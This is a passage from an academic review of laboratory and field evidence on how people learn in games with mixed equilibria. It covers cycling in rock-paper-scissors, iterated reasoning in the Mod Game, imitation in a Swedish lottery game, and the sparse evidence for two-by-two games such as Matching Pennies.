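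In both games and at both levels of stakes, average play was close to equilibrium, but people chose an action more often when it was the best reply to the opponent's last action than they did overall. With high stakes in the symmetric game, they played the three strategies 31, 35 and 34 per cent of the time, which is closer to equal thirds than to the equilibrium of 28, 33 and 39 per cent. If both players always chose the best reply to the opponent's last action, they would play each strategy a third of the time, because they would pass through the three strategies in turn.

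Over all 100 rounds, cycling was about as strong in the stable game as in the unstable one. The dependence between the two players' choices did change in the direction that learning theory predicts, growing from the first half to the second in the symmetric game and shrinking in the rescaled zero-sum game. Like Cason and colleagues' groups, the players cycled even in the game where learning theory predicts that cycles should fade.

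### Reasoning ahead

A player who has just played rock and notices that the opponent replies to the last move will expect paper and choose scissors. If the opponent anticipates this, they choose rock. This kind of reasoning might bring people to the equilibrium faster, or at least break up the cycles.

In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) found cycles that depend on iterated reasoning. In their Mod Game, each member of a group picks a whole number from 1 to 24, arranged in a circle so that 1 comes after 24. Players earn a point for every other player whose number is exactly one below theirs. The groups went round the circle in stable cycles. Players moved forward as if they were reasoning roughly two steps ahead, and this increased by about half a step with each session they played.

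This result directly answers Mailath's objection. Players who notice the cycle speed it up. Someone who expects the group to move from 10 to 12 chooses 13, and when everybody does this, the group moves faster in the same direction. The result may not carry over to Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because players in the Mod Game can do well by moving round together, with many of them earning points in the same round.

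### Which mechanism?

Many of these results fit more than one way of learning. For example, the tendency to repeat a winning action and change a losing one could come from reinforcement, because a win strengthens the action just taken. It could also come from best-replying to the opponent's last move, because the winning action was already the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, the two explanations differ mainly in which action a player switches to after a loss and in what players do after a tie, so an experiment has to report those choices separately to distinguish the explanations.

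The evidence from the four-strategy game favours reinforcement. Cason and colleagues estimated that people gave close to zero weight to the payoffs they could have earned with other actions, whereas belief learning would give those payoffs full weight. The students could have taken them into account, since they saw the payoff table and the opponent's choice after every round. By contrast, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins's players reacted to the opponent's last action, which suggests belief learning with a very short memory. The continuous-time experiment also fits belief learning, but in that experiment players had the calculation done for them on screen.

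None of these experiments gave people a clear opportunity to see what others in their role had earned and imitate them. The best evidence on imitation comes from *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2018), which covers a Swedish lottery game in which players picked a number from 1 to 99,999 and the lowest number picked by only one person won. The lottery data cover the first 49 days, with about 54,000 bets a day at 10 kronor each and a top prize of at least 100,000 kronor. A laboratory version had numbers up to 99, about 27 players per round and a prize of $7, and players learned only the winning number and their own result.

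Almost nobody wins the lottery game, so players who learned only from their own wins would barely change their choices. Yet choices moved quickly towards the equilibrium. The overlap between the actual and equilibrium distributions rose from 45 per cent in the first week to 73 per cent in the last. It would have been about 87 per cent if everybody had played the equilibrium. Average choices rose and fell with the previous winning numbers. Mohlin and colleagues explain this with a rule under which everyone becomes more likely to choose numbers close to those that have won. In the lottery, this rule's squared error was less than half that of the equilibrium prediction. In the laboratory, the two fitted almost equally well over all rounds, though the rule fitted better in the first few.

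If players don't also imitate nearby numbers, the lottery's imitation process on average follows the replicator equation multiplied by the expected number of players. People who imitate can therefore come close to a mixed equilibrium and stay near it. In this game, a number becomes less likely to win as more people choose it, which moves players away from popular numbers. In Matching Pennies, a popular action for player 1 changes what player 2 should do, and player 1 has a reason to switch only after player 2 adjusts. The lottery supports imitation as a way of learning, but it doesn't show that imitation causes cycles.

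### The evidence for two-by-two games

The clearest laboratory cycles come from games with three or more strategies, mostly played in groups. There is much less evidence for games like Matching Pennies. Mookherjee and Sopher had 20 pairs. Shachat and Swarthout compared their learning programs with 20 human pairs in Pursue-Evade and 15 in Gamble-Safe, with each pair playing 100 or 200 rounds. In Pursue-Evade, the average frequency of Left rose over time in both roles and was higher for column players than for row players, although both roles play Left two thirds of the time in equilibrium. In Gamble-Safe, one player in two of the pairs eventually always chose the safe action while the other always gambled. These results depart from equilibrium, but a rising average over 20-round blocks is not a cycle.

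A cycle would be almost impossible to detect in a session of 200 rounds. A pair that followed Cross's rule with a step size of 0.1 would complete only one or two small cycles of Matching Pennies in that time, and nobody could distinguish them from noise. Averaging over pairs doesn't help, because their cycles are out of phase.

A better test would use the design that worked for rock-paper-scissors, with one group of people in each role and choices that adjust gradually in continuous time. In one version, people would see the payoff of every action. In another, they would see only what others in their role had earned. If people imitate, play should cycle in the second version too. Researchers could also check whether the cycles keep their size, as the replicator equation predicts for Matching Pennies, or shrink towards the equilibrium, as they would if people moved gradually towards the best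 reply.
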